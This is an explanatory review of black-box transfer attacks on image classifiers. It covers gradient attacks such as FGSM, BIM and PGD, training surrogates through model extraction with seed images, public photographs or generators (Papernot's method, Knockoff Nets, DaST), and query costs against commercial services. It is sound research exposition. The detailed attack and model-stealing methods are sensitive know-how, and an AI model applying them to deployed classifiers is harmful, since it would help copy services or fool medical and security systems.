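# Training surrogate models for black-box transfer attacks without the target's training data

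## What is a surrogate attack, and what does the attacker lack?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "stop sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers (the weights) a developer sets by training on labelled pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture that it had classified correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to describe this weakness. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

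Anyone with a classifier's weights can find adversarial examples for it with little computation, but most companies that deploy a classifier do not grant this white-box access. In a surrogate attack, the attacker instead obtains a second classifier, the surrogate (many papers call it a substitute, clone or student), computes adversarial examples on it, and submits them to the target model, the classifier under attack. The attack works to the extent that both networks are vulnerable to the same examples.

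Training a surrogate requires images, ideally the ones the target was trained on. A real attacker often won't have those, and the methods in this field are different ways to work around this.

### Loss, gradient and three standard attacks

A classifier turns a picture x into a probability for every class. A loss function, J(x, y), measures how wrong the result is, where y is the true class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.30 if it is 0.1.

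During training, the developer computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(x, y). It has one number per pixel value, whose sign shows whether raising that value would increase or decrease the loss.

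Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change. The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A small change η then raises the loss by about η · g, where g is the gradient. This increase is largest when every pixel value changes by the full ε, with the same sign as its entry in g.

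Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and models rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A common budget of 8/255 therefore means eight steps out of 255. For three pixel values with invented gradients, one FGSM step looks like this:

| Old value | Gradient | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.02 | +8 | 108 |
| 200 | −0.0001 | −8 | 192 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −8 | 0, since values cannot fall below 0 |

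The second and third gradients differ by a factor of 5,000, but FGSM lowers the corresponding values by eight each because it uses only the gradient's sign.

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that such faint changes have large effects because, over short distances, a network behaves much like a linear function, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. With n inputs and weights of average size m, an FGSM step can shift the sum by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.001, a step of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 4.7. Random noise that moves each value up or down by the same 8/255 would typically shift it by about 0.01, because the contributions mostly cancel.

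The straight-line approximation gets worse with distance, so it helps to take several short steps and recompute the gradient each time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM); many papers call it I-FGSM. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and the clip operation pulls every value back to within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 (out of 255) per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten at a budget of 8. A pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after eight steps and stays there. One whose gradient alternates ends close to where it began, so BIM produces a finer pattern than FGSM.

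Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the third standard attack. In the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard, it runs the same iteration as BIM but starts from a random point within the budget, and often repeats the run from several such points. "Projection" means moving a picture back inside the allowed region, which for a per-pixel budget is the same as clipping. The software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) therefore implements BIM as PGD without the random start. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual pictures and found that the final losses were very close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

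All three attacks have untargeted and targeted versions. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack is much harder and must produce a specific wrong class chosen by the attacker, so it moves down the loss for that class instead of up the loss for the true one. "Targeted" refers to this chosen class, not to the target model, which both versions have.

### Transfer and the attack success rate

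An adversarial example transfers if it is computed on one model and also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this in the same 2013 paper. They split the 60,000 training pictures of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained small networks on each. They computed adversarial examples on one network and enlarged the perturbations somewhat. These examples fooled a differently built network from the same half 98% of the time, and an identically built network from the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of the same strength caused errors in under 3% of cases. The attack's success rate was less than half as high across the two halves, even though they came from the same collection and so differed about as little as two sets of training data can.

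A high success rate on the surrogate also predicts transfer poorly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many attacks under one protocol, with 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They computed the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tested them on other models, including VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT, which uses the quite different transformer design.

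| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Fools ResNet-50 | Fools VGG-16 | Fools ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| BIM with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |

BIM is twice as effective as FGSM on the surrogate but clearly worse on both of the other models. The usual explanation is that BIM's repeated steps overfit to details peculiar to the surrogate. With momentum, which averages the direction over successive steps, BIM fools both of the other models slightly more often than FGSM does. All three models classify pictures from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, so these failures occur even when the surrogate and target share their classes and much of their training data.

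The table reports attack success rates. Wang and colleagues define the rate as the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, but this definition doesn't specify which pictures to count. Suppose a target classifies 800 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 240 of those 800, while the other 200 stay wrong. The success rate is 30% if we count only the pictures that the target originally classified correctly, and 44% if we count all 1,000. With all 1,000 counted, an attack that did nothing would score 20%. Some papers instead report the fall in accuracy, which is 24 percentage points here.

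Many papers therefore count only pictures that the target classified correctly before the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 samples that every surrogate and every target in the comparison classified correctly. This makes the rates comparable across models but leaves out pictures that some of the models misclassified. The budget matters as much as the counting rule, and a rate at 16/255 is a poor guide to the rate at 8/255.

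### The assumption of shared training data

Most of these experiments give the attacker a lot of information, even though papers call them black-box attacks, meaning that the attacker cannot see inside the target. Mądry and colleagues described a transfer attacker who may know the target's rough architecture and its training set. *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (2024) states that most earlier work trained the surrogate on the target's own training data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, reviewed 18 earlier techniques and found the same overlap in most of them. The overlap is unintentional. Researchers download several ready-made ImageNet models, which share training data, and use one as the surrogate and the rest as targets.

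Outside the laboratory, it is a strong assumption that the attacker has the target's training data. For example, a hospital that trains a classifier on its own patients' scans can offer predictions to other clinics without releasing the scans, and privacy rules may forbid their release. An outsider can find public medical images, but they will come from other machines and other patients, with labels for other conditions. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) classes an attacker with access to similar training data as "grey-box", between black-box and white-box. By that standard, much of the literature on black-box transfer is about grey-box attacks.

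### Four axes of attacker knowledge

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), gives a finer description. It sorts attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker can do and what the attacker has at the start.

| Axis | Positions, from least to most helpful to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final attack | none; interactive |
| What the target returns | top label only; scores for the top few classes; a score for every class |
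| Quality of the attacker's data | no overlap with the target's data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | too little to train a useful model; enough |

Someone who writes a malicious program may be unable to query the victim's malware detector, and so gets no feedback before trying to evade it. Other attackers can query the target as many times as they can pay for. If the target returns only its top class, the attacker has label-only (or hard-label) access. If it returns a probability for every class, the attacker has probability (or soft-label) access. Commercial services often provide something between the two. For example, Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes, according to Suya and colleagues.

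On the quality axis, "overlap" refers to how closely the attacker's data matches the target's in kind of image and classes, so the attacker doesn't need the same files. Fresh samples from the same source count as complete overlap, as with the two halves of MNIST in the 2013 experiment. The quantity axis has no fixed threshold, but Suya and colleagues suggest that an attacker could call the data sufficient once a surrogate trained on it comes within a chosen distance of the target's accuracy.

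Suya and colleagues placed 164 attacks from 2014 to 2023 on this grid. Queries and return values together give four columns, and data quality and quantity give six rows. Of the 24 cells, 12 were empty, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data with partial or no overlap. They called this "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario", because an attacker can collect any number of roughly similar pictures from the internet but can rarely sample from the target's private source.

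Part of the gap in the grid comes from how the attacks were classified. An attacker who downloads a public model and never touches its training images counts as having no data. Several attacks that use ImageNet models against unrelated targets are therefore listed as "insufficient", although those models were trained on ample, mismatched data. DaST, a 2020 method that trains its surrogate on generated images, is listed under complete overlap. The remaining gap is narrower than the grid suggests. Hardly anyone had studied attackers who collect a large mismatched dataset and train on it themselves.

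Work since 2024 has begun to fill this gap. In the clearest case, Jalwana and colleagues wrote a crawler that gathered about two million pictures from Flickr and Google by searching for ImageNet class names. They trained surrogates on a hand-cleaned part of this collection, using up to 25 classes with roughly 1,000 training pictures each, and attacked ImageNet models without querying them. Three different groups of these surrogates lowered the targets' accuracy by 54 to 58 percentage points. Comparable groups trained on the targets' own data and all 1,000 classes lowered it by 58 to 72 points. The two sets of surrogates differ in both their pictures and their number of classes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the data. It does show that an attacker with scraped pictures keeps most of the effect, at least when the searches use the target's own class names.

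Two works from 2026 partly address this gap. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) allows the attacker's images and labels to differ substantially from the target's, but it assumes a small collection, of as few as 1,000 samples, and access to the target. *TransferBreaker* (2026) assumes ample public data but studies speech recognition. It tests a defence against an attacker who trains a surrogate on one large speech collection while the target is trained on another, and it includes a surrogate trained on the target's own data for comparison. There is still little work on this setting for image classifiers, and the least studied case is an attacker with a large collection that has no overlap with the target's data.

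### Routes to a surrogate

An attacker without the training data can proceed in four ways, which differ in what they demand in its place.

If the target accepts queries, the attacker can send it other pictures, record the answers and train the surrogate on the resulting pairs. This is a form of model extraction, the copying of a model through its public interface. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how prediction services that charge by the query make such copying possible, and uses the term fidelity for how closely the copy matches the original. An attacker who only wants adversarial examples may not need a perfect copy. Suya and colleagues argue that the surrogate only has to share the target's weak spots, which should be easier than matching its output on every input. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can use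 it to make any number of adversarial examples without further queries, whereas some other attacks have to query the target again for each picture.

An attacker with no suitable images can use a generator, a network that turns random noise into images, and query the target to label them. The literature calls this data-free because no real images are used to train the surrogate. The attack can still require a very large number of queries. According to Suya and colleagues, the data-free extraction method DisGUIDE uses at least 4 million on models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

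An attacker who can neither query the target nor use its training data is in the no-box setting. The attacker can collect a few images of the kind the target handles, such as faces photographed under similar conditions, and train a small surrogate on those alone.

The remaining route is to borrow a public model that someone else trained for another purpose. This requires no queries, training images or training run. How much the attack assumes depends on where the model came from. If its developer trained it on data close to the target's, the attacker benefits from that overlap without holding any of the data. Suya and colleagues therefore grade such attacks by the data used to train the borrowed model.

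## Can a few seed images or unrelated public images stand in for the training data?

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need labelled images, because the target's answers serve as labels, but still has to find useful images to send. The two earliest solutions are to start with a handful of relevant images and alter them, or to send many public photographs that may be unrelated to the target's task.

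### Growing a training set from seed images

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the target's top label and knows neither its architecture nor its training data. Their attack has five steps:

1. Collect a small set of seed images that resemble the target's inputs, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate. It is enough to know the general task; a convolutional network suits most image classification.
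3. Send each new picture to the target and record the label.
4. Train the surrogate on all the pictures labelled so far.
5. Make an altered copy of each picture, add the copies to the set, and return to step 3.

The fifth step is Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each of the surrogate's outputs with respect to each pixel value. For a picture x, the attacker needs only the row for the label that the target gave, written Õ(x), and computes

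x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_Õ(x)(x) / ∂x)

where F_Õ(x) is the surrogate's output for that label. The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

The arithmetic resembles FGSM, but this step raises the surrogate's output for a class instead of the loss. If the target labels a picture "3", the step moves every pixel value by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the surrogate's output for "3". If the target then labels the new picture "8", the surrogate was wrong about that region, and the next round of training corrects it. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the surrogate needs the most examples along the directions in which its output varies most. They later improved the method by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds, since repeated steps in one direction push pixel values to the limits of their range. After nine rounds, this raised the surrogate's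 agreement with one neural-network target from 78% to 89%.

Each round doubles the dataset, so n seed images become n · 2^ρ images after ρ rounds. Each image needs one query, so 100 seeds require a total of 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. To limit this growth, the attacker can run the first few rounds normally and then alter only a fixed number of randomly chosen images per round. With three normal rounds and 400 images in each of the next seven, the total falls to 800 + 7 × 400 = 3,600 queries.

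Random noise would be a simpler source of queries, but surrogates that Papernot and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise failed to learn. They suspected that noise is too unlike the target's real inputs. A picture of random pixels almost never resembles a digit, so the target's label for it gives little information about where the boundary between a 3 and an 8 lies. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), however, Truong, Walls and colleagues queried a classifier of photographed house numbers (the SVHN dataset) with completely random inputs and obtained a copy with over 84% accuracy. They attributed this to the simplicity of the task. They also used distillation, which normally trains the copy on the target's probabilities, and these give more information per query than a label does.

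### Results on hosted classifiers

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on commercial services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They uploaded the MNIST digits, let each service train a classifier automatically, and then attacked the classifier using only the labels it returned. They computed FGSM examples from the 10,000 MNIST test images, with ε = 0.3.

| Service | Surrogate | Seeds | Queries | Target misclassifies |
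|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | neural network | 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | neural network | 100 digits drawn on a trackpad | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | logistic regression | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | logistic regression | 100 MNIST test images | 800 | 88.94% |

The result with trackpad digits is the most relevant to an attacker without the training data, because the other seeds came from the MNIST test set. The targets had not trained on that set, but it comes from the same source as their training data. Replacing those seeds with digits drawn on a trackpad lowered the attack's success rate by only about 5.5 percentage points.

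The absolute rates make the attack look stronger than it is. A budget of 0.3 is 76.5/255, almost ten times the common 8/255. People can still read a digit after such a change, but the budget has a large effect on success. Against a target that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the rate was 22% at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5. The rates also include pictures that the targets misclassified before the attack, which were about 8% of the total for Amazon and Google. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier that is especially easy to fool.

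A mediocre surrogate can be good enough for this attack, although accuracy seems to help. The surrogate seeded with trackpad digits classified only 67% of test digits correctly, against 81% for the one seeded with MNIST images. On a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer have no strong correlation. But in their own comparison of nine surrogate architectures on MNIST, where transfer ranged from 43% to 76%, the correlation was about 0.9, or about 0.8 without the surrogate that shared the target's architecture.

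The method's main limits are that it needs relevant seeds and scales poorly. Papernot and colleagues used up to 1,000 seeds for the traffic signs, which are 32-by-32-pixel colour images. With 1,000 seeds, six rounds of doubling would take 64,000 queries, more than the 35,000 images used to train the target. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes such augmentation as successful only on small datasets. The altered copies also stay close to their seeds, so they add little variety. *DaST* (2020) uses a generator instead of seeds.

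### Querying with public photographs

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, went for variety instead. Their attacker takes a large public collection, sends some of its pictures to the target, and trains a surrogate on the answers. The pictures need not show any of the target's classes. A photograph of a kitchen sent to a bird classifier still returns a probability for each of 200 species, and the surrogate learns to reproduce those probabilities by minimising

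L = −Σₖ pₖ · log qₖ

where pₖ is the target's probability for class k and qₖ is the surrogate's. This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the target's probabilities in place of a single true class.

The attacker can choose pictures at random or with a learned policy. The policy groups the public pictures by their existing labels, such as "goldfinch" or "tiger", and keeps a preference score for each group. It draws pictures from a group, queries the target, and raises the group's score if the reward is above the recent average. The reward is higher when the target's answers have high confidence, when they cover many classes, and when the surrogate's answers differ from them. Against the bird classifier, the policy learned to pick mostly birds and other animals.

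Orekondy and colleagues copied four targets using 60,000 queries each, with the query images drawn from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they also queried the targets with their own training images. The table gives accuracy on each target's test set.

| Target's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target | Surrogate, target's own images | Surrogate, random ImageNet images | Surrogate, learned policy on ImageNet |
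|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

Surrogates trained on random public photographs from ImageNet scored 2 to 8 points lower than those trained on the target's own images. The gap is smallest for birds, where only 1% of the classes overlap. One reason is that the overlap figure leaves out related classes, such as ImageNet's general "hummingbird" class, when the target has three separate hummingbird species. Another is that the ImageNet attacker sent ten times as many queries, because the bird dataset has only about 6,000 training images. Results with a second public collection, OpenImages, were within 4 points of ImageNet's on every task.

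The learned policy helped modestly on three tasks and did worse than random choice on the eye scans. Orekondy and colleagues attributed this failure to the eye classifier giving confident answers to every picture, which left the policy with no useful signal. The policy helped much more when the collection also contained the target's own training images. It then reached 68.3% on birds with 10,000 queries, while random choice needed 60,000.

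The attacker had some help in these experiments because all four targets and the surrogates started from ImageNet weights. Although the ImageNet photographs were unrelated to the target's final task, the target had already learned from ImageNet during pretraining. A target trained from scratch on private data might be harder to copy.

The attack also depends on how much information the target returns. When Orekondy and colleagues kept only the top label, the surrogate that classified 256 kinds of object retained 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had reached with full probabilities. It retained 91% with the top two probabilities and 96% with the top five. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) describes the loss in existing methods under label-only access as catastrophic.

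In a test on a commercial service that recognises facial attributes, the surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy for about $30 in queries. Such services charged one or two dollars per thousand queries at the time, so 60,000 queries would have cost $60 to $120. The service returned nothing for pictures without a face, so the attacker needed public photographs of faces to avoid wasting money on arbitrary images.

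*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) confirmed that 100,000 random ImageNet images are enough to copy complex targets that started from pre-trained weights. It also found that copies were worse when the surrogate's architecture differed from the target's, according to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). Orekondy and colleagues had seen little such effect between two common architectures.

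### How close the public images must be

Knockoff Nets works best when the public collection is broad and the target's inputs are ordinary photographs. Truong and colleagues tested less favourable pairs, using a target that classified the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10 with 95.5% accuracy. A surrogate trained with queries from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, reached 93.5%. Surrogates trained with SVHN house numbers reached at most 66.6%, and those trained with MNIST digits at most 37.2%. When the researchers blended CIFAR-10 pictures with SVHN or MNIST pictures, the surrogate's accuracy fell as the SVHN or MNIST share grew.

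The CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence about unrelated images, because both CIFAR datasets come from the same larger collection. Later evaluations often use the same pair. *HODA* (2021), for example, tests a defence against Knockoff Nets by querying a CIFAR-10 target with CIFAR-100 images and vice versa.

At the other extreme, *MAZE* (2020) reports that querying a classifier of small greyscale clothing pictures (FashionMNIST) with MNIST digits gave a surrogate with only 0.41 times the target's accuracy. The images in both sets have the same size and format, so a format mismatch cannot explain the failure. Digits also vary little, and they may never trigger the features that separate a shirt from a coat. The poor results with MNIST and SVHN therefore mix two causes, distance from the target's data and lack of variety.

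Public photographs lose most of their variety when they are shrunk to fit a low-resolution target. A street scene reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels, for example, has no colour and little detail, and it doesn't look like the digits or clothing that such a target might classify. The target may then give similar outputs for very different photographs, which leaves the surrogate little to learn from.

Specialised targets are harder to copy this way because public photographs may not show the distinctions they rely on. Grading diabetic eye disease, for example, depends on small lesions in the retina, which ordinary photographs don't show. The surrogate for this task kept 82% of its target's accuracy. Guessing among five equally common grades would give 20% accuracy, and the surrogate kept about 73% of the target's advantage over that baseline.

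*SecurityNet* (2023), which tests attacks on a large collection of public models, found that copying worked less well for many of them when the query images came from a different distribution than the training data. It also found no benefit from larger surrogates, whereas Orekondy and colleagues had found that larger ones copied better. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) examined attackers who already hold some of the target's training data and add ImageNet queries. The more training data they held, the less the extra queries helped.

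### From accuracy to transfer

Orekondy and colleagues trained their surrogate to perform the target's task well and did not use it to make adversarial examples, so their accuracy figures are only indirect evidence about transfer. *Black-Box Dissector*, a later paper on copying models, erases parts of the query images to get more information from a target that returns only labels, and reports that this also improves transfer attacks.

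Recent studies still tend to separate the two aims. *Gecko* (2026) describes a classifier whose first stage is publicly available and tests how easily an attacker can copy the whole classifier. The attacker queries it with ImageNet pictures, as in Knockoff Nets, and success is measured by the surrogate's accuracy. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) measures transfer, but its training images come from a ready-made image generator. It also counts only the examples that fool the surrogate, and defines transfer as the share of these that also fool the target. If 80 of 100 examples fool the surrogate and 60 of those fool the target, this measure gives 75%, while dividing by all 100 gives 60%.

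Jalwana and colleagues trained surrogates on scraped photographs without querying the target, and found that surrogates with more classes generally transferred better to ImageNet targets. Queries might remove the disadvantage of having too few classes, because the target's outputs cover all its classes whatever the images show.

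## How can a generator replace the training data?

An attacker who uses seed images or public photographs must have them before the attack starts, and they work badly when they differ too much from what the target normally classifies. A generator removes the need to find images, because the attacker trains it during the attack to produce images that make good queries.

An image doesn't have to be recognizable to be a useful query. If the surrogate's output for an image already matches the target's, training on that image changes little. The attacker therefore trains the generator to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ, trains the surrogate to match the target on those images, and repeats. This procedure, called adversarial distillation, began as a way to compress models, and its developers could use the original model's weights.

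### Compressing a model whose data are gone

Knowledge distillation trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher), usually on the teacher's own training images. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, considered teachers whose developers had released the weights but not the data. They wrote that developers commonly do this because the images are private, are valuable property, are too numerous to distribute, or no longer exist.

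An ordinary image generator would not help, because training one takes real images. Micaelli and Storkey instead started with an untrained generator and an untrained student. For each generated image, they compared the teacher's probabilities tᵢ with the student's probabilities sᵢ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵢ tᵢ · log(tᵢ / sᵢ)

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each iteration took one gradient step on the generator to increase D, and then ten steps on the student to reduce it. Once the student matches the teacher on the current images, the generator can only increase D by producing different ones.

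After 80,000 iterations, the student correctly classified 83.69% of CIFAR-10's real test images, although it had never trained on a real image. The teacher scored 94.73%, and a network with the student's architecture scored 91.04% when trained on the full dataset. The student also learned to match the teacher's internal activations, which required access to the teacher's weights. Without activation matching, accuracy fell by about 2 points on average.

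The generated images began as coarse textures and soon turned into fine patterns that mean little to people. On these images, the teacher's top class had an average probability of about 0.8, while the student's had only about 0.3. Micaelli and Storkey inferred that the generator was producing images close to the decision boundaries where the student's predicted class changes.

They then ran a test directly relevant to transfer. They took real test images that both models assigned to the same class and changed them in 100 gradient steps, computed on the student, towards each of the other classes. At every step they compared the two models' probabilities for the new class. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was 0.22 for the student trained on generated images and 0.68 for a student distilled from real images. The test had no perturbation budget, so these figures are not attack success rates. But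 they suggest that adversarial distillation is good at copying how the target's output changes when an image is altered, which is what an attacker needs.

Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, used a similar procedure but measured disagreement by the average absolute difference between the two models' outputs. The gradients of the divergence and of the squared difference shrink as the student approaches the teacher, which leaves little signal for training the generator. At a difference of 0.01, for example, the squared difference has a slope of 0.02, while the absolute difference has a slope of 1.

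Fang and colleagues also compared generated images with the alternatives. The table gives the student's accuracy on real test images.

| Images used for distillation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training images | 93.9% | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Related public images (STL-10) | 91.2% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| Unrelated street scenes (Cityscapes) | 44.5% | 13.3% | 35.2% |
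| Random noise | 10.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Generator | 93.3% | 67.7% | 73.5% |

The generator did about as well as a closely related public collection and far better than an unrelated one. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Fang and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy each run reached. Identifying that peak requires labelled test images, which someone without data would not have.

### What changes when the target is a black box

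To train the generator, one has to know how the disagreement d changes with each pixel value of the image x. A pixel affects d through both models' outputs, s for the surrogate (the student's role) and t for the target (the teacher's):

∂d/∂x = (∂d/∂s)(∂s/∂x) + (∂d/∂t)(∂t/∂x)

An attacker can compute everything here except ∂t/∂x, which requires the target's weights. Fang and colleagues call this gradient "indispensable" in the early stages of training, because a randomly initialised student gives no useful information about how to find images on which the models disagree.

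The attacker can estimate the missing factor with extra queries or leave out the second term. *DaST*, the 2020 method that introduced data-free surrogate training for adversarial attacks, leaves the term out. According to *MEGA* (2022), *DaST* treats the target's output as a constant vector. The target still labels every image, but the generator is updated as though those labels would stay the same if the image changed.

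### One round of DaST

*DaST* describes its training as a two-player game between the generator and the surrogate, with the target as referee. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw random noise z and a class number n, and feed z to the generator's branch for class n to produce an image x.
2. Send x to the target and record the answer.
3. Update the surrogate's weights to reduce d, its disagreement with the target on x.
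4. Update the generator's weights to reduce the generator loss, which is low when d is high and the surrogate assigns x to class n.

In practice, each round uses a batch of images. The measure of disagreement depends on what the target returns:

| Access | Disagreement d for one image |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | √(Σᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)²), the Euclidean distance between the two outputs |
| Label only | −log s_y, where s_y is the surrogate's probability for the target's label y |

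A generator trained without real data may produce images that the target assigns to only a few classes, and the surrogate would then learn nothing about the others. *DaST* therefore gives the generator a separate branch of layers for each class, followed by layers that all the classes share. It also adds a label-control loss, L_C = −log sₙ, which is high when the surrogate gives the requested class n a low probability, sₙ. Ideally this loss would use the target's probability for class n, but training the generator on that would require the target's gradient, which the attacker doesn't have. The surrogate's probability is a poor substitute at first but improves as the surrogate comes to resemble the target.

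The full generator loss is

L_G = exp(−d) + 0.2 · L_C

The first term, exp(−d), equals 1 when the models agree perfectly and falls towards 0 as they disagree more. Each further increase in disagreement earns a smaller reward, whereas −d would reward disagreement without limit. *DaST* uses exp(−d) to keep training stable.

For example, suppose that there are three classes, the requested class is 1, the target returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the surrogate returns (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Then

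d = √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = √0.14 ≈ 0.374

L_C = −log 0.4 ≈ 0.916

L_G ≈ exp(−0.374) + 0.2 × 0.916 ≈ 0.688 + 0.183 ≈ 0.87

The surrogate's update keeps the image fixed and changes the weights so that the surrogate's output moves towards the target's. The surrogate's probability for class 1 rises from 0.4 towards 0.7, and its other two probabilities fall.

The generator's update changes the image while keeping the surrogate fixed, and the two terms of the loss conflict in this step. The first term rewards images that move the surrogate's output further from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which means a lower probability for class 1, while the label-control term rewards a higher one. The next table shows two possible changes to the image, with the target's output treated as constant.

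| Surrogate's output | d | exp(−d) | 0.2 · L_C | Generator loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), current image | 0.374 | 0.688 | 0.183 | 0.871 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), more disagreement | 0.510 | 0.601 | 0.241 | 0.841 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), less disagreement | 0.245 | 0.783 | 0.139 | 0.921 |

Disagreement wins in this case, so the generator moves towards images that the surrogate is less likely to assign to class 1.

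Treating the target's output as constant is only an approximation, however. Suppose that the new image also shifts the target's output, from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Its distance from the surrogate's new output of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) is then still 0.374, so the models disagree no more than before, even though the generator's loss appeared to improve. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2022) argues that this kind of training is unstable because disagreement is hard to measure in a black-box setting.

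With label-only access, if the target's label is the requested class and the surrogate gives that class probability p, then d and L_C both equal −log p. The generator loss becomes p − 0.2 · log p, whose two terms balance at p = 0.2, where the loss is lowest. Training therefore favours images that the target assigns to the requested class but that the surrogate gives only about a 20% chance of belonging to it. The surrogate can usefully learn from these mistakes, as long as the target's label doesn't change during training.

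### Results on digits and small photographs

*DaST* tests the method on three targets. For MNIST, the target is a network with four convolutional layers and the surrogate has five. For CIFAR-10, the target is VGG-16 and the main surrogate is ResNet-50. The third target is a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In each case, the baseline is a surrogate trained on real images from the target's dataset. The table gives success rates for untargeted BIM on images that the target classified correctly before the attack, with the surrogate's accuracy on real test images in brackets.

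| Target | Baseline, real images | Generated images, probabilities | Generated images, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.70% | 96.36% (97.82%) | 64.61% (83.95%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.18% | 59.71% (25.15%) | 28.42% (20.35%) |
| Azure digit model | 66.25% | 96.42% (79.35%) | 98.35% (90.75%) |

When the attacker could see the target's output probabilities, the surrogate trained on generated images matched or beat the baseline on all three targets. This is possible partly because that surrogate learned from the target's outputs, including its errors, while the baseline learned only from the dataset. The comparison shows that a generator with millions of queries can replace the real images, but not that generated images are better, because an attacker with real images could send those to the target too.

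The most surprising result is on CIFAR-10, where the surrogate fooled the target about as often as a ResNet-50 trained on the real data, despite classifying only 25.15% of test images correctly (guessing would give 10%). An inaccurate surrogate can still have useful gradients. However, the data-free surrogate's perturbations were about 17% larger on average, with a Euclidean size of 1.18 against 1.01. Assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, these correspond to typical changes of about 5.4/255 and 4.6/255 per value. The ResNet-50 also did better under untargeted PGD, with a success rate of 35.40% against 29.10% for the data-free surrogate.

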